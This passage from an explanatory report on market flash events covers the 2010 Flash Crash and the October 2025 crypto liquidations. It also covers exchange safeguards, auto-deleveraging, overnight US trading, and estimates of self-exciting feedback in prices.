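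The CFTC and SEC staffs based their description of the E-mini's fall partly on an early version of the study, so the study is not independent support for their account.

### What the pause can explain

The timing suggests that the pause helped prices recover. The E-mini stopped falling when CME stopped matching orders. After trading resumed, prices wavered for about five seconds, then began to climb quickly at 2:45:38.

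The five-second pause was long enough for a program to send new orders but too short for an investment committee to make a decision, so any slow buyers it brought in must already have been watching the market. More likely, the pause interrupted the chain of stop orders and let orders build up for the reopening auction. In the model, trading stopped when the discount was largest, so nobody had to sell into an almost empty order book.

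Prices can recover quickly without a trading halt. Treasuries in 2014 and the yen in 2019 reversed without one, and sterling reversed in 2016 while futures were stuck at their price limit. On 6 May 2010, realistic quotes for Accenture returned within seconds, although no rule halted trading in the share on all venues.

The pause in E-mini trading may have helped in 2010. Had trading continued, the next stop orders might have pushed its price far below 1056, and a deeper fall could have caused more firms to stop trading. But buyers might also have arrived a second later without the pause. We can't tell from the trading records which would have happened, because they contain only one such pause.

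### The broken link between futures and funds

Arbitrage normally connects a seller in one market with buyers in others. Menkveld (2017) explains in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that a large seller who loses this link can sell only to buyers in the same market.

In the earlier example, suppose that three of the nine market makers trade the future and six trade an ETF on the same index. While arbitrage works, all nine share the risk and the discount is 10 cents. When arbitrage stops, only the three futures market makers share the risk of a futures sale, and the discount rises to 25 cents. Because no market maker has left, the price recovers if arbitrage resumes.

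Menkveld and Bart Yueshen looked for breaks of this kind by measuring how far prices for the same thing differed between venues. The gaps became unusually wide seconds before the steep fall, between the E-mini and SPY and in the 31 S&P 500 shares that crashed most heavily. For 3M, the midpoint between buying and selling prices on BATS drifted away from the midpoint on other exchanges just before the plunge. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares in which arbitrage broke first also crashed first.

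When the break was widest, sellers offered the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Yueshen estimates that Waddell & Reed lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by trading when it did, or about 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of its sale.

Most of the E-mini's rebound came before its usual link with SPY returned at about 2:55, so renewed arbitrage between the two is very unlikely to have started the recovery, though it may have finished it.

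It is also unclear whether the price gaps before the crash were a cause or an early symptom. Nervous firms may withdraw from several venues at slightly different times, which would produce both the gaps and the fall. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". Yueshen hopes that a measure of such gaps could one day give investors three to ten minutes' warning, compared with the few seconds Menkveld describes for 2010.

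### A simulated market that repairs itself

*Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) simulates a market in which fast traders both cause crashes and end them. The market has 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones, and the simulation was run 50 times, for 1,200 one-minute sessions each. The slow traders act every 10 to 40 minutes, following either the recent trend or an estimate of value. Each fast trader acts only when the last price change exceeds its own threshold, then buys or sells at random.

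The researchers counted a flash crash whenever the price fell by at least 5% and recovered within 30 minutes. The simulated market produced an average of 8.8 flash crashes per run, each lasting about 14 minutes. It produced none when the researchers removed the fast traders.

A crash begins when only a few fast traders are active and most of them happen to be selling. If each trader is equally likely to buy or sell, the chance that at least three of four are sellers is 31%, but the chance that at least 30 of 40 are sellers is about 0.1%. The crash prompts many more fast traders to act because the price change exceeds their thresholds for trading. Their orders divide fairly evenly between buying and selling, so the order book fills on both sides.

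Fast traders also cancel old orders quickly. The researchers varied how long an unfilled order from a fast trader stayed in the book.

| Minutes an order stays | Flash crashes per run | Average length in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 20.1 |
| 15 | 1.7 | 19.0 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 24.0 |

When orders stay in the book longer, crashes happen less often but usually last longer, because quotes placed at the bottom of a crash remain and new trades keep happening near those prices. A fee on cancelled orders might therefore make crashes rarer but recoveries slower.

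The simulation has no trading halts, so it shows that a market can in principle recover without one. It is much weaker evidence about 2010, because the simulated recovery depends on the assumption that a violent price move brings fast traders in. On 6 May 2010, many firms had instead set their programs to stop trading in response to such a move.

Real high-frequency traders do some of the refilling. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' share of the waiting offers that traded rose from 34% to 38% just after the best offer moved up. But they hold too few contracts to absorb the selling themselves, so they sell the contracts on until they reach a buyer who can hold more.

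### Crashes that last a second or two

Single shares jump or drop suddenly far more often than whole markets do, so researchers can count how many of these moves reverse. In *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017) searched trading in S&P 500 companies during 2007 and 2008 for moves of at least 0.8% in one direction, within 1.5 seconds and over at least ten trades. They found 5,529, and slightly more than half were upward.

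They then measured how much of each move the next 100 trades reversed. If a share drops from $50 to $49 and then trades at $49.80, it has recovered 80%. About a quarter of the moves had recovered at least that much after a single trade. However, fewer than 40% recovered completely within 100 trades, and about 30% recovered less than a fifth. (Some of the instant recovery comes from the method. In 78% of cases the researchers marked the end of a move by the first trade in the other direction, so that trade was bound to recover something.)

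When a price recovered after one trade, one large order had probably used up the offers near the current price, and the next trader did not have to accept a price so far away. No halt or human decision can explain such a recovery. In about 60% of the cases, a single order had moved the best price by at least 0.5%. Depth also made a big difference. Goldman Sachs, whose order book had many empty price levels, had 124 of these events in 2008, while Apple, with a much fuller book, had nine.

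Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, extended the comparison to 100 actively traded shares in each of 2014 and 2021, and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 were in American Airlines on 28 January, as traders rushed to buy back shares they had sold short. The gap between buying and selling prices typically widened before an event began, and the largest jumps tended to come with little trading, which suggests missing orders rather than unusually heavy selling or buying.

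Prices recovered in a similar way in every period. Right after a sudden move, most stayed near the extreme. Within 50 to 100 trades, it was clear whether a share would recover almost fully or only partly. In 2021, prices reversed less after upward jumps than after drops, perhaps because investors expected shares to keep rising.

Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the mix of human and automated traders makes little difference. The similarity between periods supports this conclusion, since automated trading grew a great deal from 2007 to 2021. But their data do not identify who traded, so they could not test it directly.

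### False news and denials

Prices can also fall and recover because traders briefly believe something untrue. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell about 1% within minutes. The AP and the White House denied the report, and the index recovered almost as quickly.

On 7 April 2025 an error pushed prices up rather than down. US shares were falling after the tariff announcement when a headline spread that the White House was considering a 90-day pause. The S&P 500 swung from a loss to a gain of more than 3%. The White House called the report false, and the gain disappeared within minutes.

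Yueshen counts the 2013 fall among flash crashes, but it reversed for a different reason. In Grossman and Miller's model, the false report lowers the price at which traders expect to sell later, while the discount market makers require need not change. The recovery therefore required a denial from someone who knew the truth and whom traders trusted. More market makers would not have brought the price back while everyone still believed the report.

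Two days after the false headline, President Trump did pause most of the new tariffs for 90 days, and the S&P 500 closed 9.5% higher. Traders on 7 April had correctly judged that such news would raise share prices sharply, and their only mistake was believing that it had happened.

### Events chosen because they reversed

People call a violent price move a flash event because it reversed. Flash events therefore almost always reverse, but we can't infer from this how likely the next sudden fall is to reverse. Prices stayed down after the slides of October 1987 and March 2020, so those are not called flash events. Jacob Leal and colleagues applied the same condition in their simulation, counting only crashes that recovered within 30 minutes.

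This also makes it hard to find out what causes recoveries. Suppose 40 of 100 sudden falls reverse, and that trading paused during 30 of those 40 and during 45 of the other 60. Pauses were equally common in both groups (75%), so they made no visible difference. Someone who studies only the 40 flash events would see that most included a pause and might conclude that pauses help, without seeing that they were just as common in the falls that did not reverse.

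Studies of very short crashes avoid this problem because they select events by speed and size, whether or not prices then recover. In these studies, fewer than 40% of the moves reversed completely within 100 trades, so full, quick reversals are less common than the famous cases suggest. The result may not hold for a whole market, though, because a 0.8% drop in one share strains buyers far less than a 5% fall in the S&P 500. Hautsch and Horvath's study of Nasdaq pauses has a similar advantage because they compared price moves regardless of whether the moves reversed.

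## October 2025 and after: crypto liquidations and round-the-clock trading

On 10 October 2025 bitcoin fell about 16% within hours, roughly three times the fall in US share prices during the Flash Crash. Much of the selling came from forced liquidation, which probably also drove the yen up in 2019. No rule could halt trading on every crypto platform at once, and nobody had the authority to cancel trades across them.

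### How a $1,000 stake becomes a $9,100 sale

Most leveraged bets on crypto-assets use perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset such as bitcoin and never expire. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) reports that trading in them on centralised platforms reached nearly $58.5 trillion in 2024, compared with $17.4 trillion for the assets themselves. Traders deposit only a fraction of a position's value. Some platforms allow positions of up to 125 times the deposit, while CME's limit for index futures is around 10 to 15 times.

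Suppose a customer deposits $1,000 and takes ten times leverage when bitcoin costs $100,000. The position is 0.1 bitcoin, worth $10,000.

| Bitcoin's price | Customer's loss | Left of the stake | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95,000 | $500 | $500 | nothing |
| $91,000 | $900 | $100 | starts to close the position |
| $90,000 | $1,000 | $0 | should already have closed it |
| $88,000 | $1,200 | minus $200 | has to find the missing $200 |

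A 10% fall would wipe out the customer's stake, so this platform liquidates the position after a 9% fall. It places an order to sell 0.1 bitcoin, worth $9,100, more than nine times the customer's stake. If many such orders arrive together, they push the price down and trigger more liquidations.

If the order fills at $88,000 instead of $91,000, the customer's stake does not cover the loss. The platform takes the missing $200 from a reserve, usually called an insurance fund. If the reserve runs short, the platform closes the positions of customers who are making money, a process called automatic deleveraging.

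In the example, a customer with an equal-sized bet on a fall would have gained $1,200 at $88,000. The platform can close the two positions against each other at $90,000. The losing account then ends at zero, and the winner receives $1,000 instead of $1,200. Most platforms rank winning customers by their profit multiplied by their leverage, and close positions starting from the top of the list. According to Chitra, well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures takes place on exchanges that use this ranking.

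Because the platform matches the two customers directly, no sale reaches the order book, and the closure doesn't push the price down further. But it can still do harm by breaking a hedge, as the US law firm Seward & Kissel points out. An investor who owns $10,000 of bitcoin and has bet the same amount on a fall should be indifferent to the price. If the platform closes the bet, the investor is left with unprotected bitcoin in a falling market and has a reason to sell it.

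Clearing houses in ordinary markets can also make surviving members share a loss, but they generally do it by hand, and members can go to court afterwards. Automatic deleveraging is instant and final. According to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), a steep rise in the price of nickel in March 2022 threatened to use up the London Metal Exchange's reserves against defaults. The exchange used its authority to cancel the day's trades.

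### The fall of 10 October

That Friday evening President Trump announced a 100% tariff on all Chinese imports from 1 November, according to the data site CoinGecko. The regular session in US shares had ended, but crypto trades around the clock.

Many traders had borrowed to bet on rising prices. In perpetual futures, when the future costs more than the asset, those betting on a rise make regular payments to those betting on a fall. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* reports that these payments had risen from around 10% a year to nearly 30% by 6 October. At that rate, a trader with ten times leverage would have paid about 0.8% of their stake a day to keep such a bet open.

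Bitcoin fell from $121,000 to $102,000, according to a report by Glassnode and Fasanara relayed by Beetnic. Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* puts the low between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC. Some smaller tokens lost much more of their value on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Binance partly blames limit orders that customers had placed years earlier, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). These old bids seem to have had the same effect as stub quotes in 2010, since they were still in the order book after more serious buyers had left.

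The usual measure of the damage is the $19.3 billion of positions that platforms closed within 24 hours. CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena’s USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash* reports that figure from the data firm CoinGlass, which counted nearly 1.7 million affected traders. CryptoSlate's *How $150 billion was liquidated from crypto market in 2025* explains that such counts give the full value of the positions, including the borrowed part. At ten times leverage, customers would have put up about $1.9 billion of the $19.3 billion.

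The count may also be too low. It includes only about $2.4 billion from Binance, less than from either of two smaller rivals, Hyperliquid and Bybit. Jordi Alexander, founder of the trading firm Selini Capital, noted that the value of open contracts on Hyperliquid alone had fallen from $15 billion to $6 billion and suspected that the total was enormous, according to ForkLog. But that value also falls when customers close positions by choice or when prices drop, so the decline doesn't give a better count.

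Several large platforms, including Hyperliquid and Binance, resorted to automatic deleveraging, according to reports cited in *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026). Chitra used Hyperliquid's public records to reconstruct what happened there. The platform closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, in more than 40 rounds. Chitra compared this with methods that take only as much profit as the shortfall requires, and estimated that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million too much from its winning customers.

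The deleveraging may have hurt Hyperliquid's business later. By the end of November the value of its open contracts was still down by nearly half, while Binance's had recovered, and some traders blamed the deleveraging. Chitra also proves that within the paper's model no deleveraging method can fully protect the platform's solvency, its future revenue and fairness to traders at once.

### A dollar token at 67 cents

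USDe is a token meant to be worth $1. Seward & Kissel note that it fell to about 67 cents on Binance but stayed within 0.3% of a dollar on the decentralised exchanges Curve and Uniswap. Ethena, USDe's issuer, kept redeeming it throughout. Ethena's founder, quoted in The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy*, said it processed $2 billion of withdrawals in 24 hours. The tokens WBETH and BNSOL, which represent holdings of the crypto-assets ether and solana, also fell far below their usual value on Binance.

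The low prices hurt customers who had used these tokens as collateral. Suppose a customer had deposited 10,000 USDe to support a position that required $8,000 in collateral. With USDe at 67 cents on its exchange, Binance would have valued the deposit at $6,700 and closed the position, although the tokens were still worth almost $10,000 elsewhere.

The gap between USDe's price on Binance and its redemption value resembles the gap between ETFs and their holdings in 2010. An arbitrageur could in principle have bought USDe on Binance for 67 cents and redeemed it for a dollar. But Binance's system for moving assets between customers' accounts was impaired from 21:18 to 21:51, according to AMBCrypto's summary of the exchange's later report. That may have kept some buyers from moving their money to where they could buy at the discount.

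Some commentators blamed USDe for the whole crash. Binance replied that the severe drop in the three tokens began after 21:36, 15 minutes after the market's low. It also said that about 75% of the day's liquidations came before the tokens were mispriced, according to Datawallet's *October 10 (10/10) Explained*. Binance had an obvious interest in this account, but if its times are right, the tokens cannot have caused the main fall. They could still have contributed to the remaining quarter of the liquidations. CoinGecko found that the big exchanges were still disputing who was to blame nearly four months later.

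Binance paid about $283 million to customers whose positions it had closed because of the three tokens. On 14 October it promised another $300 million to customers who had suffered forced liquidations, and $100 million in cheap loans to institutions, as Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reports. Binance later credited customers with a total of more than $328 million, according to Datawallet. It is unclear how much of the money promised on 14 October that total includes.

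Because Binance compensated customers instead of cancelling trades, purchases of USDe at 67 cents stood, and buyers who had already resold it did not owe tokens they no longer had. But compensation depends on the platform having the money and choosing to spend it. A customer whose position Binance closed at 21:20, when bitcoin was at its low, had no claim to the first $283 million.

### What limited the damage

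Forced selling stops when few borrowed positions are left to close, and automatic deleveraging probably ended it sooner by removing positions without selling them in the market. It also kept losses from accumulating on the platforms, none of which failed on the scale of FTX, the exchange that collapsed in 2022. This mattered even to customers who had borrowed nothing. Platforms often lend out coins from customers' savings products, and these customers are unsecured creditors if the platform fails, according to a Particle News summary of a report by the Bank for International Settlements.

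Forced liquidation limits unpaid losses, but Reverre, writing for the London Stock Exchange Group, argues that it further strains liquidity when the market can least bear it. A platform that closed positions more slowly would send fewer sales into a depleted order book but would risk larger unpaid losses.

Prices recovered more slowly than in a typical flash event. According to AMINA Bank's *Market Update* (2025), bitcoin regained about two-thirds of its fall in five days and was back at $115,000 by 15 October. Ether had risen from $3,400 to $4,140. The tariff announcement was real news, so a full recovery was not to be expected. AMINA took BlackRock's purchase of more than $2.6 billion of bitcoin "last week" as a sign that institutions were buying the dip, but most of that week came before the crash.

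### Two crashes on single platforms in 2026

Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest crypto exchange, caused a flash event on Friday 6 February 2026. An employee meant to reward customers with 2,000 won each (about $1.40) but entered bitcoin as the unit. Bithumb credited 620,000 bitcoins to several hundred customers, according to The Korea Herald's *How Bithumb error created 620,000 ‘ghost bitcoins’ on ledger*. The exchange held fewer than 43,000, nearly all of them belonging to other customers.

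Some recipients sold at once, and bitcoin's price on Bithumb fell by 17%, from 98.29 million won to 81.1 million. Prices elsewhere did not fall with it. Crypto Valley Journal's *Bithumb accidentally distributes USD 44 billion worth of Bitcoin to users* quotes a statement in which Bithumb said that the price was back to normal within five minutes and that a safeguard had prevented a chain of forced liquidations.

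Bithumb froze the affected accounts within 40 minutes of the mistake and took back 618,212 of the bitcoins the same day. It could do so because the coins were only entries in its own database and had not moved on a blockchain. Recipients had already sold the other 1,788, and Bithumb had to pursue them for the proceeds. It promised to pay customers who had sold at the low prices 110% of their losses. Lee (2026), in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*, puts the eventual compensation at about 2.5 billion won.

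The Korea Herald's *Beyond a 'fat finger'* blames the concentration of trading, brokerage and custody in one company, which let a typing error go straight into live trading. That concentration also made the error easy to undo, because Bithumb could correct its records without anyone else's consent. Upbit, its larger rival, says its own system blocks any payout of coins it does not hold.

Nine months later, on the night of 20 to 21 November, the price of bitcoin in Canadian dollars on the exchange Kraken fell from about C$83,800 to C$24,250. In Kraken's US dollar market, bitcoin cost about US$57,600, or about C$82,500 at the previous day's exchange rate. Libnanews' *Bitcoin on Kraken* counts 976 trades in the quarter-hour of the low, totalling 22.38 bitcoins. Compared with the US dollar market price, sellers in that quarter-hour lost at most about C$1.3 million. Others had sold at poor prices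 earlier in the night.

Kraken keeps a separate order book for each currency, as UA.News' *Bitcoin on Kraken Canada fell to $17,000* explains. The platform seems to have lacked buyers with Canadian dollars. Even a US dollar, normally worth about C$1.43, sold there for as little as C$0.30. An arbitrageur with US dollars could not easily help, because converting them to Canadian dollars on Kraken would have meant a huge loss, and bringing in Canadian dollars from elsewhere may have been difficult on a Friday night.

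This was slower than a flash event. The selling lasted about 12 hours, and the price did not begin a sustained recovery until about 09:45 UTC, nearly two hours after the low. Kraken said it had handled the orders properly and found no intrusion, and it let every trade stand. It did not say who had sold or why.

### US shares at night

US stock trading is moving towards crypto's round-the-clock hours. Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and three other exchanges planned to add a session from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m., starting on 6 December 2026. With the existing early and late sessions, this would leave a one-hour break each weekday evening. Smaller venues already offered night trading, but it made up only 0.9% of US share volume in August, according to UA.News' *US exchanges launch 23-hour stock trading from December 6*.

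The new hours suit investors in Asia, who account for roughly 80% of night trading, but order books are thin at that time. Gupta's *Nasdaq, NYSE to begin 23-hour US stock trading on December 6* quotes Bidisha Chakrabarty, a finance professor, as saying that the gap between buying and selling prices has been about three times as wide at night. A Bloomberg analysis cited in Gupta's *23×5 trading begins Dec 6* found that these hours account for about 5% of trading in S&P 500 futures but 14% of the daily variance in price.

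The 20% price bands for the new session give low-priced shares little protection. Under the SEC's order, each band must be at least $3 from the reference price for a share that closed at $1 or more. A $10 share can therefore fall 30% overnight, to $7. For a $3 share, the lower band is zero, so it doesn't limit the fall. The bands are also wider for ETFs that multiply an index's moves, at 60% for a fund built to move three times as far as its index.

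The exchanges copied the 20% bands from venues that already traded at night and intend to propose revised bands once they have data from the new session. Because a halt lasts for the rest of the night, a seller who needs cash at 10:00 p.m. might have to wait six hours.

Other rules address the problems of 2010 more directly. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca will not accept market orders at night, so nobody can sell there without naming a minimum price. Nasdaq will also reject limit orders priced more than 10% or 50 cents from a reference price, whichever is greater, as PolicyRisk's *Nasdaq Goes Nearly 24/7* explains. For a $10 share the limit is $1, much tighter than the price band. Nasdaq must also stop trading a share if its listing exchange halts it, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Arnold & Porter Discusses SEC Approval of Nasdaq Proposal* (2026).

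Nasdaq told the SEC that it would also rely on its rules for canceling clearly erroneous trades during the night session, as exchanges already do in the early and late sessions. During the day, a trade inside the price bands now normally stands. Someone who buys at a bargain price at 3:00 a.m. may therefore be less sure of keeping the trade than someone who buys at noon, which could discourage buyers when there are already fewer of them.

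### Shares that settle at once

The New York Stock Exchange is also developing a separate platform where tokenised shares would trade around the clock, if regulators approve it. A tokenised share is a digital token that represents a share and can change hands on a blockchain. Payment and delivery can then happen together within seconds instead of on the next business day.

The main argument for instant settlement is that neither side has time to default. If an investor buys $1 million of shares and the seller goes bankrupt before delivering them, replacing the shares after a 5% price rise costs an extra $50,000. Today a clearing house carries this risk and demands collateral from brokers to cover it. In January 2021, during a rush to buy GameStop shares, the US clearing house asked the broker Robinhood for about $3 billion, and Robinhood stopped its customers from buying several popular stocks.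 Its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, then called for real-time settlement, which would leave no unsettled trades to cover.

Instant settlement requires traders to have the full amount of cash or shares for each trade, since a clearing house can no longer net their purchases against their sales. A market maker with $10 million in cash could buy only $10 million of shares before it had to sell some or borrow. In a sudden fall, when market makers have to buy first and sell later, this limit could leave fewer buy orders in the order book.

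Instant settlement also makes mistakes harder to undo. In 2010, the exchanges needed a few hours to decide which trades to cancel. In that time, a tokenised share bought for a cent could pass through several owners, some of them on platforms outside the exchange's authority.

A platform could keep the ability to undo transactions by holding new purchases on its own ledger for a few hours before customers could withdraw them, or by reserving the power to reverse transfers. Bithumb relied on this kind of control to recover bitcoins it had credited to customers by mistake. Under either arrangement, a buyer's ownership would not be fully final, which gives up part of the intended benefit of instant settlement.

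## The conditions that made flash events stoppable and reversible

Six conditions, including the delay between a trade and its settlement, have helped stop flash events or undo their losses. For each condition, the table gives one event in which it held and one in which it failed.

| Condition | Held | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers can judge value without relying on the moving price | US shares, 2010: the companies were worth about as much as ten minutes earlier | USDe, 2025: Binance valued collateral at the collapsed price on its own exchange |
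| Buyers have money and don't have to sell when prices fall | E-mini, 2010: enough investors bought to match the sellers | British gilts, 2022: indebted funds had to sell, and other buyers waited |
| A venue can stop the trades that matter | E-mini, 2010: sellers had almost nowhere else to trade the contract | Sterling, 2016: CME paused futures, but most trading took place elsewhere |
| Safeguards act at the speed of the programs | E-mini, 2010: CME's computer paused trading by itself | Knight Capital, 2012: a faulty program ran for about 45 minutes |
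| Trades are on record but have not settled | US shares, 2010: exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades | Hyperliquid, 2025: the platform closed winning positions instantly and finally |
| Prices recover before margin calls and failures spread | US futures and shares, 2010: clearing members paid on time | October 1987: CME's clearing house was late in paying two members |

Not every event needs all six. Treasury prices came back in October 2014 without a halt or a cancelled trade.

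Value is easiest to judge when an asset makes payments. A buyer of a Treasury note can add up the interest and the final repayment, and a buyer of an S&P 500 future can look at the profits of the companies in the index. Bitcoin makes no payments, so its buyers depend more on past prices and on prices at other exchanges. Other exchanges' prices are a good guide when the problem is limited to one exchange, as at Bithumb in 2026, but not when prices are falling on all of them.

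A buyer also has to be able to keep the position if the price falls further. Someone who borrowed most of the purchase price may be forced to sell, adding to the selling pressure.

Buyers who can hold their positions don't have to be large. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that between 2:46 and 3:00 on 6 May 2010, while the E-mini was rising, its ten biggest net sellers sold a net 67,544 contracts and its ten biggest net buyers bought a net 49,180. Smaller accounts must have bought the other 18,000 or so. More than 4,500 accounts traded the contract that half-hour.

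### The payments due after the crash

At the end of each day, a futures clearing house settles its members' gains and losses in cash, using each contract's closing price. On 6 May 2010, CME's clearing house moved $4.07 billion across all its contracts, about $2.9 billion of it for customers and the rest for members' own accounts. ICE Clear US, which served another futures exchange, moved about $750 million. The CFTC and SEC staffs reported that every payment arrived on time.

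The recovery reduced the amount that firms with losing positions owed at the close. For example, a firm that had bought one E-mini at 1,142 would have been losing $4,300 at the low of 1,056. If the closing price was 1,125, it would have owed only $850.

The clearing houses for shares and options demanded substantially more collateral on Friday morning because of the previous day's falls and volatility, and their members met those demands on time. But the clearing houses' figures cover only their members, so they don't show how many customers failed to pay their brokers.

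The time of day also helped. If the same fall had come an hour and a quarter later, shares would have stopped trading for the day near their lows. Brokers and clearing houses would then have had to use those prices to decide overnight how much margin to collect.

### How one sale leads to others

The feedback ratio, n, is the average number of further sales that one sale sets off directly. If n is 0.6, then 100 sales set off 60 more, those set off 36, and so on. The total for each original sale is

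1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − n)

which is 2.5 when n is 0.6. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of CME's market data, uses the same sum for orders that trigger other orders. It works only when n is below 1. At 1 or above, the average total has no limit, although in a real market sellers eventually run out of things to sell or new buyers arrive.

The total is much more sensitive to n when n is close to 1. A rise from 0.6 to 0.65 increases the total from 2.5 to about 2.9, while a rise from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it from 10 to 20. n can also change within seconds. It rises when the order book empties, because each sale then moves the price further and triggers more stop orders.

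When n is above 1, the speed of selling becomes critical. If n is 1.1 and each round of selling takes ten milliseconds, the number of sales per round doubles in about 73 milliseconds, before a person could react.

Simple rules can produce a high feedback ratio if enough orders respond to the same price, and the programs following them don't need minds or goals. A stop order triggers when the price reaches a set level. Waddell & Reed's program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume.

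### Two linked markets

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an index future and a fund tracking the same index each have a feedback ratio of 0.6. If the two are not linked, one outside sale of futures leads to 2.5 sales in all.

Now suppose that each sale in either market also sets off 0.3 sales in the other, because arbitrage passes selling pressure between them. Each sale then sets off 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 others, and the total across both markets is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. If the cross-market ratio is 0.4 instead, each sale sets off one more on average, and the total has no limit. The ratio within each market is still 0.6, which would look safe to someone who measured only that ratio.

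The next table shows what happens with a cross-market ratio of 0.3 if the fund's exchange halts trading just after the outside sale of futures.

| What happens to orders to sell the fund | Sales of futures | Sales of the fund | Fund sales still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt, so they trade | 5.7 | 4.3 | 0 |
| They wait for the halt to end | 2.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| They move to the futures market | 10 | 0 | 0 |

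If the orders wait, the futures market has to absorb only 2.5 sales. But if trading in the fund resumes and nothing else has changed, each waiting sale leads to ten in all. The resulting 7.5 sales bring the total back to 10, so the halt has only postponed them.

The halt reduces the total if conditions change while trading is stopped. If sellers cancel half the waiting orders, the total is 6.25. If new buyers arrive and the ratios fall to 0.4 within each market and 0.2 across them, the total is about 4.4.

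If the orders move elsewhere, the total is the same as without a halt, but one order book has to absorb all of it. That book would empty faster, so the ratio would probably rise, and at 0.95 the total would be 20. CME's pause in 2010 mostly made E-mini sellers wait, while the New York Stock Exchange's slow mode let brokers send their orders to other markets.

Individual shares can be closely linked too. Braun and colleagues found that about 9% of the seconds that contained a sudden price move contained more than one. Eight occurred at 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008, all of them drops in the shares of six energy companies. Shared news could also produce such a cluster, so these figures don't prove that one fall set off another.

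For many markets, researchers put all the ratios into a matrix and calculate its spectral radius, a single number used in place of n. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) calculated it for different types of orders to buy and sell electricity. The spectral radius was close to 1 in both calm and stressed periods, and only 0.0025 higher in the stressed ones. If this is right, a market can be near the limit even when it is calm, but estimates close to 1 are controversial.

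### Attempts to measure the ratio

In 1971 the statistician Alan Hawkes described a process in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use it to model aftershocks. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied it to the E-mini. Their model says that

rate of price changes = background rate + effects of earlier price changes

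The background rate represents outside news. The effect of each price change fades with time, and n is the average number of further changes it triggers directly. (These are changes up or down in the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, not sales, so this n is only a rough guide to the ratio in the example.)

They estimated n separately for periods of 10 to 30 minutes. It was about 0.3 from 1998 to mid-2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, a rise they linked to algorithmic trading. On 6 May 2010, n rose from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95, which raises the total in the formula from about 3.6 to 20.

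Filimonov and Sornette compared the 6 May crash with 27 April 2010, when share prices fell by a similar amount after Standard & Poor's cut Greece's credit rating. On 27 April, n stayed within its normal range. On 6 May it was already unusually high at 2:30, two minutes before Waddell & Reed's program started selling. They hoped that n could give warning of flash crashes, but two days chosen afterwards don't show how often it would give false alarms.

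Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud disputed the long-term rise in n in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), but reserved judgement on the warning signal. They assumed that the effects of a price change fade much more slowly, and fitted the model to two months of trading at a time. Their estimates of n stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011.

To explain the difference, they simulated a market in which n was always 1 but reactions became faster over the years. The earlier method, applied to 30-minute pieces of this data, gave estimates below 1 that rose steadily, much like the published ones. In the slower market of 1998, many effects of a price change would have come after the 30 minutes ended, so the method missed them. By this account, feedback has become faster but no stronger. According to the review article *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), Hardiman and Bouchaud later confirmed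 their result with a method that makes no assumption about how the effects fade.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that estimating over long periods creates a different error. If news keeps a market busy for an hour and the next hour is quiet, the price changes are bunched together even if none of them triggered another, and this bunching makes the model's estimate of feedback too high. In simulations of this kind, the estimate of n was close to 1 when the true value was zero. They stood by their own estimates of 0.7 to 0.8.

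Later work confirms that the background rate matters a great deal. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) gives two estimates of n for the same trading session, 0.89 and 0.54, which imply totals of about 9 and 2. *Scale-, Time- and Asset-Dependence of Hawkes Process Estimates* (Sornette, Wehrli and Wheatley, 2020) allowed for changes in outside conditions and found that n for the E-mini was usually far from 1, whatever the length of the period, though Sornette was defending his earlier position. *The excess volatility puzzle explained by financial noise amplification from endogenous feedbacks* (Wehrli and Sornette, 2022) estimated that feedback amplifies small outside disturbances about fivefold in share-index futures and twofold in exchange rates.

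The published quotes for US shares introduce another error. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a share with a best bid of $20.00 and a best offer of $20.01. The price rises by a cent, but one exchange's new bid reaches the central data processor 0.6 milliseconds before another exchange's new offer. The midpoint therefore moves twice, and the model counts the second move as triggered by the first. Such brief states made up about half of all changes in the best quotes of heavily traded shares like this one, and they roughly tripled the measured feedback within one second. The E-mini doesn't have this problem because it trades on a single exchange.

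More data may not settle the dispute. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality*, proves that when n is near 1, the useful information depends on the number of events multiplied by (1 − n)². For a million price changes and an n of 0.999, that product is 1, which is too small to reliably distinguish 0.999 from 0.998, although the total is 1,000 in the first case and 500 in the second.

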